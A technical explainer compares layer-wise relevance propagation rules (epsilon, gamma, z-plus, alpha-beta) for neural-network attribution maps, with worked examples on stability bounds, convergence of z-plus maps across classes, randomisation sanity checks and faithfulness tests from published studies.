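The drawback is that ε can also suppress real evidence from weakly active neurons. Suppose 50 neurons with activations of 0.1 together add 5 to the class score, and one neuron with an activation of 5 adds another 5, so both groups have the same relevance. With ε = 1, the 50 weak neurons pass down only 0.45 in total, while the strong one passes down 4.17. The strong neuron's evidence would then appear about nine times as important in the map.

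### Bounds on the relevances

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, analysed how large relevances can become over many layers. They wrote LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, just as the chain rule gives a gradient. In LRP, the matrix entries are the shares z_ij/z_j, or their equivalents under other rules, instead of derivatives.

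Gradients and z-plus relevances behave differently because a derivative grows with the weights, while a z-plus share always lies between 0 and 1. If the total relevance starts at 1, z-plus keeps every relevance between 0 and 1, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. Binder and colleagues' bound for the gradient, by contrast, is proportional to the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices.

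The z-plus limit also applies to CRP. If every layer uses z-plus and the class score is positive, conditional maps have no negative values, and no pixel has more relevance in a conditional map than in the ordinary map.

For the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, the bounds do not depend on the weights either, but they grow quickly with depth, so they do not guarantee small relevances. In a network of n layers, the positive relevances add up to at most 2^(n−1) · (1 + β)^n times the starting relevance, or 524,288 times for β = 1 and ten layers. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit in this case. Each layer turns 1 unit of relevance into at most 2 positive and 1 negative units, so it can at most triple the total absolute relevance, and ten layers can multiply it by at most 3^10, or 59,049.

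Binder and colleagues also contrast the beta rule with the epsilon rule in their abstract, but they derive no epsilon bound in the main text. The contrast is plausible given the epsilon rule's formula. Its denominator is at least ε in size, so a share can be as large as |z_ij|/ε, which grows with the weights.

The gamma bound holds only under a condition. With P for the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N for the total size of its negative ones, γ must be greater than 1 and large enough that

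N / √γ < P

for every neuron that has any positive contributions. With γ = 100, the negative contributions may be up to ten times as large as the positive ones. The bound itself then allows the difference between the largest and smallest relevance to reach about 1,600 after ten layers.

In a ReLU network without biases, the limits from the previous section are much tighter. Every active neuron has P greater than N, so with γ = 100 the total absolute relevance can grow by at most 2% per layer. The condition matters when biases keep a neuron active despite a larger N, or when the activation function passes on negative sums.

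### Averaging maps over many versions of an image

Averaging several maps can reduce noise. SmoothGrad makes several copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Scientists also average maps over versions of an image with different colours or brightness, for example in medical imaging, to see which evidence the model uses regardless of these differences.

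Binder and colleagues use their bounds to estimate how many versions such an average needs. If a relevance always lies within a range of width w, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of

m = w² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

versions is within t of its long-run value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For z-plus, w is 1. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability therefore takes 185 versions. Doubling the range would quadruple this number.

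The guarantee has little practical use for single pixels. If an image has 50,000 pixels and a total relevance of 1, the average pixel has a relevance of 0.00002, far below an error of 0.1. The bound explains why z-plus averages should settle faster than gradient averages, but how much faster has to be measured.

The researchers measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and one transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each photograph, they made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 versions by adding noise or changing the colours. They averaged the maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. A smaller distance means the average was more stable.

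With z-plus, the median distance was 447 to 78,109 times smaller than with the squared gradient. These ratios are partly due to scale, since z-plus relevances add up to 1 and gradients can have any size. After the researchers scaled all averaged maps to the same length, the advantage of z-plus shrank to a factor of 2.1 to 5.1. The alpha-beta rule with β = 1 ranged from slightly worse than the gradient to about twice as good.

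Binder and colleagues presented the work, with new measurements, at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The ratios below come from the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They compare each rule with gradient times input, using 100 colour variations per average and maps scaled to the same length. A ratio above 1 means the rule's averages were closer together than those of gradient times input.

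| Rule | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2-S | Swin-V2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Alpha-beta, β = 1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lifted gamma, γ = 1,000 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

ResNet-50 uses ReLUs, so its column also compares the rules with the epsilon rule at a tiny ε. The noise in an average over m versions usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With a ratio of 5.7, the epsilon rule would therefore probably need roughly 30 times as many versions as z-plus to give an equally stable map.

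The poor results for the gamma rule are surprising, because at γ = 1,000 it should be almost identical to z-plus. The likely cause is neurons that violate the condition N/√γ < P. Suppose a neuron has positive contributions of 0.01 and negative ones of −1.009. With γ = 100, the boosted positive part is 1.01, so the denominator is 0.001 and the shares are 1,010 and −1,009. A few such neurons can dominate a map, and a small change in colour can change which neurons violate the condition.

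The lifted gamma rule prevents this by setting γ to (N/P)² for any neuron where this exceeds the chosen γ. In the example, γ becomes about 10,181 and the shares become 1.01 and −0.01. In a network without biases, the denominator (the original sum plus γ · P) is then always at least three quarters of γ · P, so it cannot approach zero. The table shows that lifting restored most of the gamma rule's stability in ResNet-50 and Swin-V2-Tiny. The benefit was smaller in EfficientNet-V2-S, where the lifted rule with γ = 100 was still less stable than gradient times input.

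The gamma results also changed between the two versions of the work. For EfficientNet-V2-S with added noise, 25 versions per average and γ = 1,000, the ratio to the squared gradient was 3.3 in the 2025 version and 0.2 in the newer supplement. These results probably depend on details of the program, so they are weaker evidence than those for z-plus, which led in both versions.

Averaging can also change what a map explains. Bykov and colleagues found that the usual noise level for SmoothGrad, 10% to 20% of the signal, is large enough to push images across the decision boundary and lower the network's accuracy. The averaged map then partly explains predictions for noisy images that the network classifies differently from the original. In their tests on handwritten digits in front of photographs, SmoothGrad lowered the largest change in a gradient map under small perturbations from 0.076 to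 0.059. Adding noise to the network's weights as well lowered it to 0.015.

In CRP, averaging works for conditional maps as well as ordinary ones. For each version of the image, the maps of all channels in a layer add up to the ordinary map, so the averaged channel maps add up to the averaged ordinary map.

### Measured robustness

Researchers have also measured how much single maps change. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, used an evolutionary search to find a separate ε, or a separate α and β, for every layer of a VGG-16. Each generation of the search tried 100 settings on a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs and kept the features of the best ones. The researchers measured average sensitivity, which is the average distance between the maps for an image before and after adding a little random noise:

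AS = E ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖,

where δ is the noise and R the map. Lower values mean greater robustness.

| Method | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1.16 |
| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 0.27 |

The table also includes LIME, which changes parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Compared with the basic rule, tuning ε lowered sensitivity by about a quarter, and the tuned alpha-beta rule lowered it by about three quarters. This fits the idea that ε dampens the gradient's noise, while separating positive from negative contributions does more to prevent it.

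The comparison favours the tuned rules, because the search could optimise them for the same measure used in the results, while the other methods had no such tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not test the gamma rule or a fixed z-plus rule. Their search range for the alpha-beta rule included z-plus, at α = 1, but they do not report which values the search chose.

The sensitivity measure also depends on the scale of the maps, because its formula does not divide by their overall magnitude. Halving every relevance would halve the sensitivity without making the pattern more stable, and a larger ε shrinks the relevances in this way. Zhang and colleagues state that the measure lies between 0 and 1, but the basic rule scored 1.16, so it is unclear how their program scaled the maps.

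An adversarial attack is a harsher test than random noise because someone chooses a small change to the input to cause as much damage as possible. Carbone and colleagues attacked networks trained on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. One of their attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel's value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error. They then measured what fraction of the most relevant k% of pixels, ranked by absolute relevance, stayed in the top k% after the attack. Two unrelated maps would score about k%, or 0.3 for the top 30%.

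LRP maps often changed considerably even when the attack failed to change the predicted class. The researchers suggest that gradients are large in directions where no real images lie and where training data does little to restrict the network's behaviour. Gradient-based attacks exploit these directions. Bayesian networks, which average over many sets of weights, had more stable maps. This improvement came from changing the network, not the propagation rule.

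An attacker can also change the input so that the map changes while the prediction stays the same. Bykov and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who found SmoothGrad more robust to such attacks. Carbone and colleagues mention similar evidence for combining several explanation methods. Both results support averaging, but they do not show which propagation rule is hardest to attack.

### Stability and sensitivity to evidence

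Robustness alone cannot determine which rule is best. A map that gave every pixel the same relevance for every image would be perfectly robust, with no noise and an average that settled after a single version, but it would be useless.

In the example neuron, changing the third contribution from −8 to −8.5 halved the activation, but the z-plus messages stayed the same when the neuron's relevance was held at 1. When the relevance falls with the activation, z-plus halves the messages to the two supporting inputs and still assigns no relevance to the third input, which caused the change. Z-plus is therefore stable partly because it ignores negative contributions, including those that affect the prediction.

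Independence from the weights has a similar drawback, because an explanation of a trained network should also depend on what the network has learned. Binder and colleagues use this independence to explain why LRP maps change little in tests that replace a network's trained weights with random ones. They describe this as robustness to large weights.

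## Does dropping negative evidence make an explanation less specific?

Z-plus maps are stable because they average over many positive paths through the network, but this averaging can also remove the differences between the maps for two classes. If a network labels a photograph "cat" and the maps for "cat" and "dog" look the same, neither map explains why the network preferred "cat". *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) argues that this happens with z-plus and several related methods because they lack negative relevance.

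### How two classes end up with the same map

Suppose a network has two neurons in each layer, and under z-plus every neuron passes 0.6 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 0.4 to the other neuron in that layer. The explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance in the left neuron, and the explanation of "dog" starts with all of it in the right neuron.

| Class | Start | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
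|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.504, 0.496) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer multiplies the difference in relevance between the two neurons by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.008 after three layers. The total relevance stays at 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the shrinking difference.

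The shares in each layer form a matrix, and propagating relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices together. In the example, the product approaches a matrix with 0.5 in every position. Such a matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. It can be written as C = c·wᵀ, and for any starting relevance v,

C·v = (w·v)·c.

The starting relevance then affects only the size and sign of the map, while c determines its pattern. Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which also hides the difference in size.

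Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under fairly mild conditions. The matrices must converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. In their proof, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix combines these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. With repeated multiplication, the cone narrows to a single direction.

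Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of this process matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications, even when half the entries were zero.

Negative shares can keep two explanations distinct. Suppose every neuron passed 1.5 times its relevance to the neuron directly below it and −0.5 times to the other neuron in that layer, which the basic rule allows. Each layer would then double the gap between the explanations. After three layers, the maps would be (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5). Each map would still sum to 1, but its values would have grown in magnitude.

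### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the argument on 200 images per network, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They first compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge according to the theory, including z-plus, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one VGG-16 example, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable after scaling.

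A second experiment showed where the information disappears. The researchers replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random numbers, propagated them down, and repeated this with other random numbers. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when two lists of relevances are proportional.

| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No convergence | No convergence |
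| Z-plus | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, β = 1 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, β = 4 | Weaker convergence | Considerable convergence |

Depth was not essential. In the small network, which has only six layers, the median similarity under z-plus was above 0.999999.

The experiments did not include the epsilon rule by name. With a tiny ε, it matches the basic rule, which did not converge. A larger ε only shrinks each neuron's messages, so it should also keep the differences between classes, although this is an inference.

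DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that negative relevance is the decisive factor. It propagates differences between an image and a reference image, and was the only modified backpropagation method that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Using negative relevance can make maps noisier and more sensitive to small input changes. The alpha-beta rule stopped converging when α and β were large enough, but its maps became rather noisy. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) found that a tiny random change to the input of VGG-16 altered the basic rule's map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

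### Replacing the weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. One version randomises more and more layers, starting at the output, and the other randomises one layer at a time. Randomising the weights makes the network's predictions meaningless, so a map that barely changes cannot be explaining those predictions. The paper reported that guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed the test.

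Sixt and colleagues found that z-plus also fails, because its maps for VGG-16 stayed similar even after they randomised several convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but left its pattern intact, as expected from a rank-one product. They therefore also compared each new map with a sign-reversed copy of the original and kept the higher similarity.

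Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map can fail this test for legitimate reasons or pass it for bad ones. Several of them helped develop LRP, but readers can check their main objections independently.

Their first objection is that noisy maps can score well. SSIM includes the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps, which is zero on average if the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that produced a new random map every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so a gradient map can score better than an LRP map without being more informative.

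The randomised network also retains part of what it learned. Binder and colleagues randomised a VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards and computed maps with the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected ones. Across five sets of random weights, the maps still showed the surface of a lake and patches of grass as irrelevant and the outline of a fish as relevant. The untouched lower layers hardly respond to uniform surfaces, so those pixels can have little effect on the layers above, and a faithful map should give them little relevance both before and after randomisation.

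Strong activations also tend to stay important when weights are randomised. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. A theorem in the paper shows that, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding a positive total contribution from the stronger group. Skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the scores of the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation would be expected to stay similar.

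Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. Other researchers found that its results depend on the setup. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained networks on images with several objects, where the label depended on only one of them. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then produced maps that differed clearly from those of a random network. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome also depends on how the random weights are drawn.

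Newer versions of the randomisation test address some of these problems. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a 2024 variant that averages results over noisy copies of the input. *REPEAT* (2024) and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describe Hedström and colleagues' efficient version, which randomises the entire network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. Randomising every layer means that no lower layers keep their learned weights, and measuring complexity avoids rewarding two maps just for being unrelated.

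These criticisms and revisions weaken the evidence from random weights, but they don't explain why z-plus gives nearly the same map for two classes in a trained network. The comparison between classes doesn't change the weights, so it is more serious evidence against z-plus, as are the cosine measurements.

### A competing explanation

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain the similarity differently. They argue that z-plus and guided backpropagation combine the weights of active neurons in a way that partly reconstructs the input image. In their theory, a map shows the information the network used rather than how much each pixel mattered. Random weights still allow this reconstruction, so the map persists when the weights are randomised.

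They tested the theory by removing weights instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons, and in convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their content, which shows that they are sensitive to some changes in the upper layers. This doesn't refute the rank-one argument, because a finite stack of layers only approaches rank one, and extreme changes to the upper layers can still affect the result. A partial reconstruction of the input also wouldn't show a user why the network chose one class over another.

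### Bringing back the differences between classes

One remedy is to use a signed rule near the output and z-plus in the layers below. This gives the classes a larger initial difference, though each z-plus layer still shrinks it. In the two-neuron example, a signed upper layer might start "cat" at (3, −2) and "dog" at (−2, 3). The gap between the neurons is then 5, and three z-plus layers reduce it to 0.04 instead of 0.008.

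Sixt and colleagues tested such a combination, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule, including z-plus, in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers, and randomising the weights changed the maps. But relevance still converged in the convolutional layers, so the upper layers could make an area of the map brighter or darker without changing which details stood out within it. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, because that network averages each channel over all positions just before its single fully connected layer, which makes the gradient returning from that layer the same at every position.

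The gamma rule offers another compromise because it retains some negative evidence. Its effect on convergence has not been tested in the same direct way, but we can infer something from the alpha-beta results. In a ReLU network without biases, the gamma rule acts at each active neuron like an alpha-beta rule with β below 1/γ. With γ = 1, β is below 1 everywhere, and the alpha-beta rule converged on both large networks even with β fixed at 1. With γ = 0.25, β can approach 4, where convergence was weaker on VGG-16. A small γ should therefore preserve more of the difference between classes than a large one, but no finite γ guarantees that the difference is preserved. This inference is uncertain because the equivalent β varies from neuron to neuron.

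Contrastive LRP instead subtracts the evidence for other classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, proposed it after finding that ordinary LRP maps did not distinguish between classes. In the version that Sixt and colleagues describe, one z-plus pass starts from the chosen class k and another from all the other classes together. The method divides each map by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive values:

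R = max(0, R_k/ΣR_k − R_other/ΣR_other).

In the two-neuron example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map gives (0.008, −0.008), and removing the negative value leaves (0.008, 0). Scaled to full colour, this looks like decisive evidence in the left neuron, although the original maps were almost identical. Subtraction makes the remaining difference visible but cannot recover details already lost in the two passes, so Sixt and colleagues do not accept it as a solution to convergence.

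Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still receive similar contrastive maps. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example where the penalty from other classes cancels the relevance of the correct hidden neuron, so the map highlights the wrong input. Contrastive maps also have a different meaning, since they can leave out features that contributed to the class score. If fur supports "cat" and "dog" equally, subtraction can remove it from the "cat" map.

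### Can the maps of two channels converge?

CRP starts its conditional maps from different channels instead of different classes, but it propagates relevance to the pixels through the same matrices. If z-plus is used in the layers below the chosen channels and the product of those layers' matrices is close to rank one, the conditional maps must have nearly the same pattern and would differ only in their total relevance.

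Each channel's total relevance would still be useful, because CRP determines it before sending it to the lower layers, but the regional rankings and the concept atlas would lose their value. With an exact rank-one product, every region would receive relevance from the channels in the same proportions, so the same channel would rank first everywhere and the atlas would have a single colour.

Achtibat and colleagues used z-plus in most convolutional layers, yet their atlas of the Northern Flicker shows different channels on the head and the body. Gibaru and Nyiri found a similar pattern with z-plus in 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs. The animals' heads received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as their bodies, and the relevance in the two regions came through largely different channels. In these published cases, the matrices were therefore not close to rank one across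 whole images.

Convolutional layers preserve location because a neuron can pass relevance only to pixels within its receptive field. In VGG-16, with a 224 by 224 pixel image, this field is 10 by 10 pixels for the third convolutional layer, 40 by 40 for the seventh and 196 by 196 for the thirteenth. Two low-layer channels active in different parts of the image therefore cannot have the same map under any rule, and relevance has few layers below them in which to mix. High-layer channels have large, overlapping receptive fields and up to twelve convolutional layers below them, so their maps are more likely to converge.

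The risk is greatest for channels that are active in the same place. Sixt and colleagues calculated cosine similarity separately at each position in a convolutional layer. A value near 1 means the relevance at that position divides among the lower channels in nearly the same proportions, wherever it came from. For example, if one channel responds to the black colour of an eye and another to its round shape, both conditional maps may correctly mark the eye but show the same details within it. A user could mistake the shared pattern for evidence that the channels detect the same thing. RelMax examples might still distinguish the channels, though the masks on those examples also come from conditional maps.

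Composition graphs have a similar weakness. Two channels can have quite different compositions at the first step down, because that step uses each channel's own shares. After several z-plus layers, however, their graphs may lead to much the same low-level channels. Z-plus layers above a channel can also affect its relevance, making the channel rankings for different classes more alike.

The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who started z-plus maps in a trained VGG-16 from the largest 10% of a layer's activations and, separately, from the smallest 10% of its non-zero ones. The two maps differed noticeably in how closely they matched the input image when they started from low layers, but this difference fell to almost zero for high layers. However, each group contained neurons from many channels, and two maps can match the input equally well without being identical.

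No published study appears to have measured how similar the conditional maps of individual channels become under different rules. The claim that z-plus can blur the distinction between overlapping high-layer channels is an inference from experiments on classes, random relevance and groups of neurons. A direct test would be quick, since the conditional maps for a whole layer take only seconds to compute. It could take pairs of channels that are active at the same positions, compare their maps under the epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules, and repeat the comparison for layers at several distances from the input.

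## Which rule does best in tests of faithfulness?

No rule does best in every test of faithfulness. In tests that score pixels in deep image classifiers, z-plus or a gamma rule with a large γ tends to do best. Tests that switch off channels are more directly relevant to CRP, and in the most detailed comparison of this kind, the epsilon rule mostly ranks first, gamma second and z-plus third.

Researchers test faithfulness in two ways. In a removal test, they delete parts of the input, or channels of the network, in order of relevance and track how the output changes. In a ground-truth test, they use data for which they decided which parts matter, and check whether the relevance falls on those parts.

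### A removal test in numbers

Suppose a class score of 10 is the sum of contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1 from four image patches. Map A ranks the patches in that order, and Map B ranks them in the order 1, 5, 3, 1. Deleting the patches one by one in each map's order gives these scores.

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |
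| Map B | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |

Map A is more faithful because its curve falls faster. Some papers report the average score, where lower is better. Others report the area between the curve and the original score, where higher is better. That area is 6.4 for map A and 5.2 for map B.

An insertion test instead starts with all the patches deleted and restores them, most relevant first, so a faithful map makes the score rise quickly. In this example, insertion also gives averages of 6.4 and 5.2, because the patches' contributions are additive.

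Deletion and insertion tests can disagree when a network has redundant evidence. Suppose either of two patches is enough for the full score of 10. Deleting the first patch changes nothing, and deleting the second as well lowers the score to 0. Inserting the first patch restores the full score, and inserting the second adds nothing.

Both curves depend only on the order of the patches. A map with relevances of 5, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same curve as one with relevances of 100, 3, 2 and 1. A removal test can therefore support CRP's ranking of channels but not its claim about how much each channel contributed. Faithfulness correlation takes the amounts into account by masking random sets of pixels and measuring how closely the change in the score follows the total relevance of the masked pixels.

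Deleting inputs in order from most to least relevant also tests negative relevance poorly. The test deletes inputs with negative relevance last, when most of the image is already gone, so a map that wrongly assigns them zero may score almost as well as a correct one.

### What replaces a deleted pixel?

A network needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a pixel means replacing it, for example with black, an average colour or random noise. The replacement can change the score. Suppose a background patch contributes nothing, but putting a sharp-edged grey square anywhere in an image lowers the score by 2 because the network never saw such squares in training. Replacing the background patch with a grey square then lowers the score by 2, and a map gets credit for marking the patch as relevant. The opposite error occurs if the evidence is a black object and the replacement is also black, because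 deleting the object changes nothing.

A generative model can instead fill the gap with realistic content, as Binder and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. This avoids the strange squares, but if the removed patch showed a dog's ear, the model might paint a new one.

Channels are easier to delete because an activation of zero is a normal value after a ReLU and means that the channel did not detect its pattern. But once a test has switched off half of a layer's channels, the remaining combination of activations may be unlike anything a real image produces.

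### Data with known evidence

Ground-truth tests avoid deletion by using images where the location of the evidence is known. Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on randomly chosen photographs, so the background could not help a network predict the digit and the evidence had to lie in or near the digit. They scored maps by relevance rank accuracy, a measure from Leila Arras and colleagues. If the digit covers K pixels, the measure is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie on the digit. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) also built a larger benchmark, *CLEVR-XAI*, from questions about computer-generated scenes, where the question determines which objects matter.

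Ordinary photographs with outlines drawn around the objects are less suitable because a network may use the surroundings, so Bykov and colleagues reported numbers only for the artificial images. For example, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found a network that used dogs as evidence for frisbees. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, they extended CRP to networks that locate objects, a version they call L-CRP. When they painted over the dog in a picture, the network no longer detected the frisbee. A map that marked the dog would be faithful, but it would score lower on a test that counted only relevance on the frisbee as correct.

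In artificial data too, localization can improve with little gain in faithfulness. In the experiments with digits, averaging gradient maps over noisy images raised relevance rank accuracy, which measures how well the maps locate the digit, from 0.73 to 0.83. Faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the maps predict the effect of masking on the output, rose only from 0.341 to 0.347, with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

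### Pixel tests on image classifiers

Researchers based early recommendations on localization tests as well as on inspecting maps. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) proposed a composite that applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, the composite aims to combine the strengths of the two rules and limit their weaknesses.

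*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) later varied γ within such a composite. It used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and a special rule for pixels in the first layer. The test joined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the map for one class fell on that class's photograph. The values of γ were 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and the limit as γ goes to infinity. In both networks tested, the higher values of γ and the z-plus rule located the right photograph well.

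This result seems to conflict with the finding that z-plus gives different classes nearly the same map. The signed epsilon rule at the top of the composite probably explains the difference, because it can still direct relevance to the right part of the grid. The grid test measures whether a map places relevance on the right photograph, not whether it marks the right details within that photograph, where z-plus maps are most likely to look alike.

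The grid is also an imperfect ground truth. The network processes all the photographs together, so a photograph of one class could raise or lower another class's score. Relevance outside the expected photograph might therefore be correct.

Binder and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the most relevant pixels first from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny. Faithfulness got worse when β was too high in the alpha-beta rule or γ was too low in the gamma rule. Both changes let more negative relevance through, which suggests that rules closer to z-plus are more faithful. However, the supplement reports curves rather than scores and compares suitable settings with deliberately extreme ones, so it shows which settings to avoid but not whether z-plus is more faithful than a well-chosen gamma rule.

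Binder and colleagues present γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate in an example that applies Swin-V2-Tiny to a picture of a tricycle. Yet Dreyer and colleagues got good results with γ = 0.25, the default in their software.

The two groups used different versions of the gamma rule. For a neuron with a negative sum, the denominator in Binder and colleagues' formula reaches zero when the negative contributions are 1 + γ times as large as the positive ones. That ratio is 11 for γ = 10 and 1,001 for γ = 1,000. Dreyer and colleagues used the generalised rule, which avoids this problem. A very large γ may therefore help mainly because it makes this numerical failure less common, not because a faithful explanation has to suppress nearly all negative evidence.

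The tricycle example also shows that faithfulness and stability are separate properties. On this network, averages of maps with γ = 1,000 converged more slowly than averages of gradient times input, yet Binder and colleagues consider that γ value suitable for faithfulness.

### Problems with a tuned comparison

Zhang and colleagues, who tuned the epsilon and alpha-beta rules layer by layer on a VGG-16, reported the widest gap between rules. They measured faithfulness correlation, for which higher is better, on ImageNet photographs.

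| Method | Faithfulness score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 2.07 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Basic rule | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.018 |
| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.058 | 0.008 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule scored about 25 times as high as the tuned epsilon rule. However, Zhang and colleagues define the score as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. The program must have computed something else, or scaled the result in a way they do not describe.

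The tuned epsilon rule also scored oddly, falling below the basic rule. The search could choose any ε above 0 and up to 1, and a tiny ε would have made the two rules nearly identical. Either the search missed a better setting or the two results came from programs that handle the network differently. The basic rule and the other baselines came from a standard software library.

Because the measure uses the absolute value of the correlation, it also does not show whether a rule assigns the right sign. Masking relevant pixels should lower the class score, so a good map should have a strong negative correlation with the score that remains. A map with all its signs reversed would have an equally strong positive correlation, and therefore the same absolute value. The comparison suggests that tuning matters for the alpha-beta rule, but the size of the difference should carry little weight in a choice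 between rules.

Zhang and colleagues say that earlier searches, including Pahde and colleagues' *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023), improved heatmaps considerably, but that they often varied only one type of rule and tried a fixed list of settings.

### Planted signals in graphs

In a biology study, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared four rules directly by planting known signals in small artificial graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network updates each node by adding up information from its neighbours. Their network had three layers of these updates, followed by an average over all nodes and a linear output.

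The researchers gave every node a small random value and then raised or lowered the values of a chosen group. The network had to predict whether the group's values were high or low. There were four kinds of signal:

- A needle was a single node in a graph of eight.
- A hub was a central node and its neighbours in a graph of ten.
- A pathway was a connected group of five nodes in a graph of twelve.
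- A cascade was a chain of five nodes, also in a graph of twelve, with values that changed progressively along the chain.

For the hub, pathway and cascade, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a true node first and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on true nodes. The z-plus and alpha-beta rules ranked a true node first only about 60% to 64% of the time and placed 55% to 67% of the relevance on true nodes. In the pathway and cascade graphs, five of the twelve nodes are true, so spreading relevance evenly would place 42% of it on true nodes.

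A small network shows how z-plus can do worse here. Suppose a signal node has a value of 2 and a background node has a value of 0.3. Two ReLU neurons compute their sum, 2.3, and their difference, 1.7. The output adds the two neurons to get 4. The background node cancels out, so it doesn't affect the score. The rules divide the 4 units of relevance as follows.

| Rule | Signal node | Background node |
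|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.84 | 0.16 |
| Z-plus | 3.70 | 0.30 |

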